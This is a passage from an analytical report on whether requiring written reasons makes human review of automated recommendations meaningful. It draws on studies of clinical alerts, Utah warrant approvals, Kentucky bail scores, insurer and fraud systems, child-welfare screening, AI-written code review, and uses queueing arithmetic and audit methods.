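| Antibiotic prompt | When a doctor orders an antibiotic for a listed diagnosis | Free text that colleagues can see, or a statement that there is none | A clear guideline | Inappropriate prescribing fell 7 points more than in control practices |
| Blood pressure alert | When a doctor opens the chart of an eligible patient | A reason from a list, but only for overrides | A guideline with many exceptions | 60% overridden, but more patients treated as recommended |
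| Warfarin block | When a doctor orders two specific drugs together | Abandoning the order, with few ways around it | A known dangerous interaction | Far fewer repeat orders, four delayed treatments |
| Riyadh alerts | About three times per inpatient drug order | A reason from a menu, then optional free text | Eleven kinds of rule, some often irrelevant | 95% overridden, mostly without a real reason |

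The most striking difference is how often clinicians were prompted. In the main antibiotic trial, each clinician averaged about four visits a month with one of the listed diagnoses, and the prompt appeared only if she ordered an antibiotic at one of them. Doctors on the wards in Riyadh faced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, too many for anyone to write a considered reason each time.

The antibiotic prompt also stated who could read the doctors' reasons. Alsaidan and colleagues mention no such reader, and physicians who had typed "CCCC" thousands of times had presumably noticed that doing so had no consequences. This fits Tetlock's view that accountability improves people's judgment only when they expect a real audience.

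The quality of the rule behind the alert also matters. A doctor justifying an antibiotic for a cold has to argue against a guideline she probably accepts, but one justifying an ordinary dose of warfarin is correcting the software's mistake and may reasonably resent having to do it in writing.

None of the trials varied these features one at a time. The clinics in Boston and the hospitals in Riyadh differed in patients, drugs, software and much else, so comparing them can't show how much each feature contributes. A hospital could test one feature by telling a randomly chosen group of doctors, but not the rest, that a colleague will read their reasons.

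### Breaking a rule and accepting a recommendation

The antibiotic trial is good evidence that requiring a written justification can change what professionals do under a real workload. However, the requirement changed how often doctors departed from a guideline that is nearly always right for these diagnoses, so almost anything that pushes doctors towards it reduces mistakes. A caseworker who reviews proposed suspensions has the opposite task, which is to notice when the software is wrong.

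In the best clinical trial, the antibiotic prompt cut departures from the guideline roughly in half compared with control practices. Suppose a text box that appears only for overrides had the same effect in the invented benefits office, where 50 of 1,000 proposed suspensions are wrong. Under ordinary review, caseworkers override 20 wrong suspensions and 19 correct ones. If the text box halved both numbers, caseworkers would catch only 10 wrong suspensions, and ten more tenants would wrongly lose their benefit. Total errors would hardly change, rising from 49 to 49.5, because caseworkers would also override 9.5 fewer correct suspensions on average.

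The office could instead put the text box on approvals, just as the antibiotic prompt was attached to the orders it was meant to discourage. Caseworkers would probably approve fewer suspensions. The effect on mistakes would depend on which suspensions they dropped, which can't be predicted from the antibiotic trial. The doctors in that trial were also defending their own orders rather than checking someone else's.

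The clinical evidence applies best where the office has its own clear rule. For example, if the office forbids stopping a payment before the tenant's deadline to reply, except in an emergency, the software could interrupt only caseworkers who try to stop one earlier. It could display the rule and prompt for a reason that the tenant's next caseworker will see. This prompt would appear rarely, and the action it discourages would usually be a mistake.

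## Records of review in courts, benefits offices and insurers

A judge reviewing a search warrant application is in much the same position as the benefits caseworker. Most courts don't record how long judges spend on each application, but Utah's computer system records it to the second.

### Three minutes per warrant

*Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyses 33,465 search warrant applications that more than 3,200 police officers sent to about 120 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The officer picks a template and fills in the place to search, the items to look for, the facts that justify the search and the officer's own experience. The system then alerts the judge on duty, who opens the application on screen. The judge must give a reason to deny it, but can approve it just by sending back a warrant that the system has already mostly filled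 in.

In Utah, the researchers measured the time from when the judge first opened the application to when the judge decided. In other states, they would have known only when the officer sent it, so they could not have separated time in the queue from time under review. Even Utah's figures are upper limits, because they can include time the judge spent editing the warrant or answering the phone.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without extreme outliers |
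|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges finished 3,684 reviews, about one in nine, within a minute. Officers can correct an application and resubmit it, and one officer submitted the same application seventeen times. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% once resubmissions are counted.

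Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In theory they should be quicker, because a judge can deny an application as soon as one necessary element is missing but has to check all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges start out expecting to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. The form may also contribute, because judges must explain a denial but not an approval. The staff who used SweetREX had the same incentive to agree rather than write an explanation, although the Utah records don't show whether any judge approved a search for that reason.

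### Did the judges read the applications?

The median approved application was 979 words long, which would take just over four minutes to read in full at the average adult speed for non-fiction of about 238 words a minute. The median approval took less than three minutes.

That comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because lawyers probably read legal documents faster than other people, and much of each application is standard wording or a list of the officer's qualifications. When the researchers used a language model to isolate the facts, the median length fell to 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at ordinary speed. A judge could therefore read the facts of a typical application and approve it in 2 minutes 50 seconds, but would have less than a minute to think about them and issue the warrant.

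The fastest reviews are much harder to defend. The researchers set aside drink-driving cases and resubmissions, which judges can reasonably handle quickly, and still found 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less. These applications were no shorter than the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The officer had written nearly 2,700 words of dense factual justification, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

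The correlation between an application's length and the time judges took to review it was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no higher when the researchers counted only the facts. Longer applications should take longer to review if judges read them, and De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that the result suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

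The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Some recorded times must include long interruptions, since one approval took 43 hours, and these can hide a real relationship. After controlling for the type of crime, the court, the time of day and the judge's background, the researchers found that every additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review. People can scan a text for particular words at about that speed, so the result is more consistent with judges skimming the text than ignoring it.

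Simple cases don't explain the short times either. Judges took a median of 1 minute 58 seconds to approve drink-driving warrants, which mostly authorise blood tests, and still only 3 minutes 11 seconds to approve all other warrants. Excluding resubmissions raised the median approval time by three seconds. Judges also took about 13 seconds less for each year they had been on the bench. They may have become more skilled or stopped looking closely, and the records fit both explanations.

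### The judiciary's reply

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio in a statement that it had pointed out errors in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

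A mean review time of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three minutes, which KSL described as an average, and with thousands of reviews that took less than a minute. A few very long reviews can raise the mean far above the median. The researchers' own mean was nearly 23 minutes, and it fell to about 9 minutes when they removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours.

Errors in the data would be more serious. Some judges had reported that the system cut them off in the middle of a review, which could have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this, but they concede that the version of the data they received would probably not have shown it. In the statement KSL quotes, the judiciary does not say which records are wrong. If it published those records, outsiders could check whether the one-minute approvals are real.

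### What a 98% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate does not prove that judges are rubber-stamping search warrant applications. Suppose officers in two counties each submit 1,000 applications, and judges in each county deny 60, all of them too weak to justify a search. Both counties have a 94% approval rate. If the first county had 60 weak applications in total and the second had 300, the judges caught all the weak applications in the first county but only 20% in the second.

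Officers have good reason to submit strong applications, because a denial wastes their time and a court may later throw out evidence from a bad search. If they expect the judge to read carefully, they will hold back weak applications or gather more evidence first. Requiring officers to write reasons for a judge might therefore prevent many bad searches before an application is submitted, and the approval rate would not measure this effect.

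This explanation depends on officers believing that the judge will read what they write, and in Utah whether the judge does so seems to vary. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80%. Most judges had a median review time of two to four minutes, but for a few it was around one minute. Judges review whatever arrives during their shift, so those in the same district should receive broadly similar applications. If they do, either the strict judges deny good applications or the lenient ones approve bad ones.

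Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application until a more favourable judge is on duty. This complicates the comparison, but it doesn't excuse the lenient judges. If officers save their weakest applications for them, those judges should deny more than their colleagues.

Checking whether judges decided correctly requires reading the applications, so the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved ones. They considered most approvals justified, but several applications had little or no basis. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two suspects without explaining how the DNA would help. The researchers then read 40 of the applications that judges had approved in a minute or less. One judge had spent 39 seconds on a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant did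 not identify the phone's owner or location, so on its face police could have taken any phone that matched.

These examples show that bad applications are approved, but not how many. The researchers gave no error rate for their sample, and they couldn't read the denied applications because the state does not keep them. Without the denied applications, nobody can calculate a false override rate either. An agency that wants to evaluate its reviewers later should keep the proposals they rejected as well as those they approved.

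Later proceedings correct few of the mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, where courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69%. Judges in Utah seem to receive no routine report on whether police found what they were looking for, so a judge who approves too many searches may never find out.

Judges may approve most applications because officers who expect careful review don't submit weak ones. This explanation is less convincing when software makes the proposals, because fraud software flags the same tenants whether the caseworker is strict or careless, unless someone changes its threshold. An office that approves 98% of its software's proposals can still argue that the software is accurate, but it needs evidence other than its reviewers' approvals.

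### Kentucky's reasons for overriding a default

Kentucky's bail judges had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the assessment from a risk formula. Kentucky officials have used such a formula since 1976 to estimate whether a defendant is likely to miss court or commit a crime before trial. The version used from March 2011 to July 2013, reproduced by the Minneapolis Fed, gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

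Judges could ignore these scores until June 2011, when House Bill 463 required them to consider the score when they first set bail. The law also made release without requiring money the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason, according to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a set of slides on the reform.

In a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The release rate rose from 63% to 67%, but it would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the default. The Intercept (2020) reports a larger early rise of 13 percentage points in the share of people released without having to post bail. Both figures may be right, because some of those people would previously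 have paid for their release.

Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared by 2016, after changes in the law gave judges more leeway. It also reports that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments, and that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. An official might have noticed this disparity if assigned to compare the reasons judges gave for Black and white defendants with the same score.

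Having to give a reason evidently did little to stop judges who wanted to set money bail. This limits what we can predict about courts from the typing experiment by Beck and colleagues. Extra work made their online volunteers object less, but judges who have firm views and know a familiar phrase to use may hardly notice it.

### How Kentucky's recommendations changed close cases

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much stronger effect in a narrower group of cases. Recommendations are hard to study because they usually arrive with a prediction, so a judge who releases more people may be responding to either. Kentucky's reform separated the two. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. Afterwards they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants whose scores were below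 a cut-off.

A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are almost equally risky, but after the reform judges received a recommendation of leniency only for the first. If judges became more lenient only towards the first defendant, the recommendation is the likely cause, since the information about both stayed the same. A general trend towards leniency would have affected both.

Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in such marginal cases. For example, if judges would have been lenient in 30 of 100 cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in about 39 to 42 with it. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50%.

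This result is consistent with judges usually overruling the default. Stevenson and Doleac counted how often judges followed the default, while Albright measured how many decisions it changed. A recommendation can change one decision in ten even if judges reject it most of the time. An office that looks only at its override rate would miss this influence.

Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for judges by reducing their liability.

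The extra effort of giving a reason may also explain the increase, and this possibility matters more for the design of review steps. The duty to give reasons arrived at the same time as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants. Judges had to give a reason for setting money bail for someone with 13 points but not for someone with 14, where there was no default to depart from. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase came from this effort and how much from judges' wish for protection. A state could separate the two by requiring reasons for every bail decision in some courts and only for overrides in others.

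Kentucky's experience is a warning against requiring reviewers to justify only their overrides when software proposes a harmful decision. Kentucky's default favoured release, so any pressure to agree with it helped defendants. In the benefits office, the same pressure would favour suspensions, mostly in close cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

### Judges who override and judges who are right

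A judge who often overrides an algorithm is not rubber-stamping its recommendations, but the overrides may still be poor decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones.

This is hard to measure from bail records because they show whether people who were released came back to court, but not what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate that, so their figure depends more on their methods than a simple count of mistakes would.

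*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about judges. It reports preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk tool. By the paper's measure, the judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations unless a bad outcome, such as a new crime, was counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The tool's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary.

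As with benefit suspensions, the conclusion depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. An office has to decide how much weight to give each error before it looks at the records, or it will be tempted to choose the weights that make its staff look good.

Outside attention doesn't reliably make overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A reviewer who looked only at the weeks before an election might have concluded that the algorithm had become more convincing.

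### An insurer's 1.2 seconds

Some records show that no careful review took place. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published internal figures from Cigna, an American health insurer. The company's PxDx system checked whether the test or treatment on a bill was on its list for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Doctors could sign off these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

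ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. No doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though it is debatable whether a judge in Utah could absorb the facts in three minutes.

Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care, though a patient could still have to pay the bill.

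The 1.2 seconds do not fully answer Cigna's first point. If a test is useless for a certain diagnosis, doctors could approve the rule instead of each case, as in the kidney study. But then the doctor's signature on each denial adds nothing, and the company should say who approved the rule and how often it is wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer eventually ruled in his favor. His medical history justified the test, although Cigna's list did not allow for it.

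Few patients appeal a denial. Cigna expected only about 5% to do so, according to ProPublica. Because appeals are so few and probably include the strongest cases, reversals are weak evidence of how accurate the other denials were.

### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

Michigan's automated fraud findings were later checked. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. When the system found a discrepancy, such as one between a worker's account and an employer's, it sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker didn't answer in time, often because the questionnaire had gone to an online account they no longer used, the system could classify the case as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

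The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud decisions in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. According to a 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, the system had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of those accusations were wrong. People had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those accusations were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

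The error rate was half as high in cases that people reviewed, but review may not have caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to people at random. Staff may have received cases with stronger evidence, in which fewer accusations were false to begin with, and may have caught no errors.

Staff could also have caught most of the system's errors and still left 44% of the final accusations wrong. Suppose the system flagged 1,000 people, 850 of them wrongly, and staff cleared 732 of those 850 and nobody else. They would have caught 86% of the errors, but 118 false accusations would remain alongside 150 true ones, an error rate of 44%. To tell these possibilities apart, the agency would need records of the accusations its staff dropped, just as the Utah researchers needed the denied warrants.

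Adding people did not make the process safe. Nearly 10,000 people were falsely accused even though someone at the agency had been involved. Fixing the questionnaires and the matching rules would have helped the accused more than adding another signature.

### When call screeners distrusted a wrong score

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, and a technical fault made it possible to show this. Call screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of the child later being removed from home. After the launch, the fault caused some of the information behind the scores to be miscalculated, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

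De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the correct scores would have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they compared the screeners' decisions when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. The screeners' decisions changed after the software arrived, so they did take it into account. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

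This is unusually good evidence because the screeners were doing their normal work and did not know they would be tested. The faulty scores were accidental, but they tested the screeners as deliberately planted errors would have.

The screeners had information that could expose a wrong score. They heard or read the caller's allegation, which the software did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the software gave a high score to a family with a minor allegation and almost no history, the screener could see that the score did not fit the case. Cigna's doctors were allowed to open a patient's file, but at a pace of 1.2 seconds per claim they had no time to do so.

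The screeners also had the authority to decide whether to investigate, and for the highest scores they could take their objection to a supervisor who knew the work. That gave them an audience closer to the one Tetlock recommends than in Kentucky, where nobody checked the text box. The study can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because the county did not vary them one at a time.

It also measured only errors caused by the software fault. It counted a score as correct if the software would have produced it without the fault, though that score could itself be wrong about a particular child. The screeners may have been good at noticing that a score did not match the family's file but no better than the software at predicting which children were in danger.

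## How much delay a justification step adds

Allegheny's call screeners could question a wrong score partly because they had time to look up the family's history. Writing reasons also takes time, but people who argue about the delay often mean different things by it. Suppose the benefits office makes caseworkers write two sentences before every decision. A caseworker might spend half a minute more on each case, and a claimant might wait half an hour longer because every case ahead of hers also takes longer. If the office must first justify the whole system in writing, it may start using the software weeks or months later.

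### One caseworker and a queue

Half a minute spent typing a justification can add almost nothing to a claimant's wait or more than double it, depending on how busy the caseworker is. Suppose she reviews claims for emergency housing payments. Software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and the recommendation has no effect until she decides. On average, ten claims arrive each hour and each takes her five minutes, so she could finish 12 an hour. But claims arrive unevenly and some take far longer than five minutes, so a queue forms, and she clears it when fewer claims are arriving.

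The simplest mathematical model of such a queue gives the average time from a claim's arrival to its decision:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (claims she can finish per hour − claims that arrive per hour)

If a reviewer can finish 12 claims an hour and 10 arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes. If written reasons add 30 seconds to each claim, she can finish only about 10.9 an hour, and the average rises to 66 minutes. Her spare time for working off the queue falls from ten minutes an hour to five.

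| Claims per hour | Written reasons | Minutes per claim | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Never | 5 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 6 | Always | 5.5 | 55% | 12 minutes |
| 10 | Never | 5 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | In one case in five | 5.1 | 85% | 34 minutes |
| 10 | Always | 5.5 | 92% | 66 minutes |

With six claims an hour, claimants would hardly notice the new rule. With ten, the office could bring the average time to a decision back to half an hour by passing about one claim an hour to a colleague. It could also require reasons only for refusals. If one claim in five is refused, the average is about 34 minutes, though the caseworker has a small incentive to pay when in doubt. If she had to write reasons for every claim and they took a full minute each, she could finish exactly ten claims an hour with no spare time, so the queue would keep growing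 as long as claims arrived at that rate.

The model assumes that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (most cases are quick and a few take very long), and that no claimant gives up. The averages describe a queue that has had many working hours to settle, so the effect would be smaller in an office that starts each morning with an empty queue.

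The result does not depend much on how variable the claims are, or on having only one caseworker. If every claim took the same time, the average at the busy rate would still double, from 17.5 to about 36 minutes. With two caseworkers sharing a queue of 20 claims an hour, the average would rise from about 16 minutes to 34. The assumption most likely to fail is that the caseworker reviews as carefully with 30 claims waiting as with three.

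The harm from a longer wait depends on what happens in the meantime. A tenant whose benefit the software has recommended suspending keeps receiving €640 a month until someone decides, so an extra hour does her no harm. An hour may matter a great deal to someone who needs a hotel room tonight. In the Philadelphia trial of a near-total block on a drug combination, four patients received urgent treatment late, which an average over all patients would not have shown.

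### How long people take to give reasons

None of the experiments on AI recommendations described earlier compared how long reviewers took with and without having to write reasons, and ordinary records are a poor substitute. Utah's judges took about four minutes longer on denials, which required a reason, than on approvals, but the applications they denied may also have been harder to judge.

The closest comparison is research on search engines. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues proposed having people who rate the relevance of web pages support each rating with a rationale. The raters copied two or three sentences from the page instead of composing an argument. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, which draws on more than 10,000 ratings by online workers, reports that experienced workers took no longer when they had to provide a rationale,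 and that the ratings were more reliable.

A careful rater has to find the relevant passage anyway, so copying it takes little extra effort. A benefits office could similarly ask the caseworker to paste in the line of the payslip that shows whose wages they are. Explaining why she doubts a tenant's account would take longer, and the web page study can't show how much longer. Its finding also concerns experienced workers, so a new form may slow people down more in its first weeks than later.

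The gain in reliability may not occur in every setting. In *ER-Test* (2022), online workers labelled 200 items, either with or without marking an explanation. Their agreement was 0.74 when they gave only labels and 0.70 when they also marked explanations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large American health system where 53,106 alerts a month interrupted staff on hospital wards and took up about 71 hours of their time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, enough to click a button but not to write a sentence about a patient. Requiring 30 more seconds of typing for each alert would have added about 443 hours a month.

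Postponing a prompt doesn't necessarily save time either. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed an alert about helping patients stop smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back. The doctors in the blood pressure trial who kept clicking "remind me next visit" may also have saved no time.

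A prompt can also feel burdensome even when it takes little time to answer. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision-support software in general practice, describes a study of alerts sent to doctors' inboxes. Doctors who felt they had too little time for the alerts were more likely to show signs of burnout, but the hours they spent on them generally did not predict it. Staff could likewise resent a new justification form even if it adds only 20 seconds.

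#### A form at the wrong moment

Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three heart wards at a London hospital. One alert asked whether anyone had assessed the patient's risk of blood clots. It appeared for every drug, and to continue, the prescriber had to either complete the assessment or press an override button and give a reason.

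Prescribers overrode 14 of 15 such alerts during ward rounds, but only 6 of 19 at other times. On rounds, junior doctors usually entered the orders while senior doctors moved on to the next patient. The junior doctors had no time for the assessment, so they gave a reason to get past the alert quickly and left the assessment until the afternoon.

Interviewees said the alert had delayed urgent drugs and sometimes stopped them altogether. One doctor entered a series of drugs, forgot to press the override button for one of them, and found out only when a colleague asked why the patient's potassium had not been prescribed. Bell and colleagues did not measure how long the delays lasted. But the example suggests a blocked order needs to stay visible until someone deals with it, because a doctor who believes she has finished won't go back to check.

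In a study by Scott and colleagues, prescribers whose alerts required no action were 3.6 times as likely to make a prescribing error as those whose alerts required one. The required action need not be a written reason, so the study supports interrupting people more than it supports asking them for a written justification.

### When AI output grows faster than review

In the queueing model, waits grow without limit once work arrives faster than people can review it. A software company reached roughly that point in 2025, but its reviewers responded by changing how they worked.

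He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

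The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. In the model, doubling the caseworker's load from six to 12 claims an hour would leave no spare time, and the queue would keep growing.

The company avoided this mainly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received a human approval without any comment.

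Written comments are the closest thing to a justification in these records. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after the increase, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had limited time or patience for writing, which did not grow with their workload. If the company had required a comment on every approval, queues might have grown longer, or reviewers might have written thousands of perfunctory comments such as "looks good".

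He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 15% longer to reach a first human review and about 20% longer from that review to completion. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The comparison was not randomised, so the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the adjustment missed.

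The company's figures show that a shorter overall delay can hide slow human review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all completed pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first piece of code to completion. That figure fell in early 2026. Among pull requests on which a person had written a comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company sped up by letting more changes bypass human review. A benefits office could shorten its average wait in the same way without deciding the reviewed cases any faster.

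#### Other software projects

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and other studies of code review found different results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests by people working with AI closed faster than those by people alone or AI alone, and most of them closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no increase.

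*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use received a review from another person. The typical rate for those with traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

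AI can help reviewers, but it also gives them more to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid. The study found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulties caused by the growing volume of code, though developers who already had too much to review may have been more likely to adopt AI.

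### Time before a system goes into use

A written case for a whole system doesn't slow down individual decisions, but it can delay the system's launch. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen Dutch pilot projects in which government organisations, mostly municipalities, tried out an assessment of an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment resembles the one that the council in the recruitment example must complete under the AI Act. The pilots show how much the weeks needed to finish an assessment can differ from the hours of work it takes.

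The standard format was five hours of discussion. That was enough for many of the organisations, and some had time left over, but in several cases it was too short to capture the algorithm's full effects. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, so the discussion took 15 to 100 hours of staff time. This excludes preparation, scheduling and any follow-up investigation, such as checking data quality.

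Most organisations spread the five hours over three days, and in some projects more than a month passed between sessions. Straatman and colleagues recommend leaving one to two weeks between sessions for reflection, so three sessions would take two to four weeks. This would delay the launch by the same amount if a council had nothing else left to do, but might cause no delay if the council held the sessions while its technicians installed the software.

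The pilots can't show how often an assessment delays a launch, because almost all of them examined algorithms that the organisations had already developed or were using. The participants were also volunteers. Several other organisations wanted to take part but had no staff available until the following year. If the law had required an assessment, they would have had to wait for staff, even if the assessment itself took only five hours.

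The assessment is hard to time. The technical team may not know the answers early in development, but if the assessment is held late, participants may spend their time on questions the team settled months earlier. One outside developer warned that this was a catch-22, and several said the client would pay for the extra hours.

The AI Act's duties for recruitment software begin in December 2027, so nobody can yet have compared launch times before and after they took effect. Until then, any figure for the delay they will cause, or for the hours providers will spend on compliance, is a forecast. Such figures deserve caution, since several organisations using the Dutch format needed more than the five hours planned for just one document.

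The wait for standards that postponed these duties doesn't count as launch delay, because companies can sell recruitment software in the meantime.

For products that need an outside assessor, the time to launch includes waiting for an assessor to become free, the assessment itself and the time the company takes to answer questions. Hiring more assessors shortens the wait for one but doesn't reduce delays caused by an incomplete file. Approval times for medical devices are of limited use here, although the comparison is natural because independent assessors already review many devices. A regulator could not tell from the total time between application and certificate which part to shorten, and a device that needs evidence from patients is a poor guide to software that scores CVs.

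### What the extra time might save

Requiring written reasons before a decision takes effect may save staff time later by reducing the number of mistakes to undo. In the invented example of 1,000 proposed suspensions, requiring reasons every time led caseworkers to catch ten more of the 50 mistaken ones. At half a minute each, writing the reasons takes 8 hours 20 minutes in total, or 50 minutes for each mistake avoided. The office saves staff time overall if handling the appeal, correcting the record and paying the arrears would take longer than that per mistake.

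This calculation depends on tenants appealing. If one in five wrongly suspended tenants appeals, an appeal has to take more than about four hours of staff time for the requirement to save time overall. The other four create no work for the office but still lose their benefit. With a benefit of €640 a month, ten wrongly suspended tenants who each went two months without it would be short €12,800 in total, which is a lot compared with one day of a caseworker's time.

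If writing the reasons takes five minutes instead of half a minute, the office spends 83 hours, or more than eight hours per mistake avoided. That may still be worth it for decisions that make people lose their homes, but probably not for ones that delay a refund by a day. The figure of ten extra mistakes caught is also an assumption. If caseworkers type the same sentence every time, the office spends the hours without catching any more mistakes.

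A study by He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that time spent on human review always saves work later. As people reviewed a smaller share of the code, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change than to add new features. These measures are crude, since an undetected security flaw would appear in neither. A software company is also more likely than a benefits office to find out about its mistakes.

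## How auditors test whether review is real, and what they have found

An organisation that rarely hears about its mistakes can have an auditor look for them. Auditors usually test a control, such as a compulsory review, in three steps. They ask whether it would work if everyone followed it, whether the organisation has put it in place, and whether it worked over a whole period. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies these steps to human review of AI and warns that organisations often skip some of them. They assume that a review exists because their policy mentions a reviewer, or that it took place because someone ticked a box.

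### One employer's rule

Suppose the council that rejected the care worker adopts a new rule. Whenever the recruitment software recommends a rejection, a recruiter must write down reasons before the applicant hears anything. After six months, an auditor examines the rule.

The auditor begins with the control's design. The commentary suggests asking what triggers a control, who performs it, what information and authority that person has, and when they act. The trigger is a weak point here because the software can also leave low-scoring applicants "on hold", and they can lose the job to someone else without anyone writing a reason. The auditor also checks the recruiters' screen, because recruiters who see only a score and a summary have little to base their own reasons on. If she finds a serious design flaw, there is no point in reading hundreds of forms.

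Next the auditor checks whether the council put the rule in place. She follows one application from the score to the rejection email. In a test copy of the software, she tries to send a rejection with an empty text box, then with a single full stop, and then through a button that rejects everyone below the threshold at once. If any of these attempts succeeds, recruiters can get around the rule. If all three fail, the block works today, but someone may have switched it off earlier, such as during a busy week.

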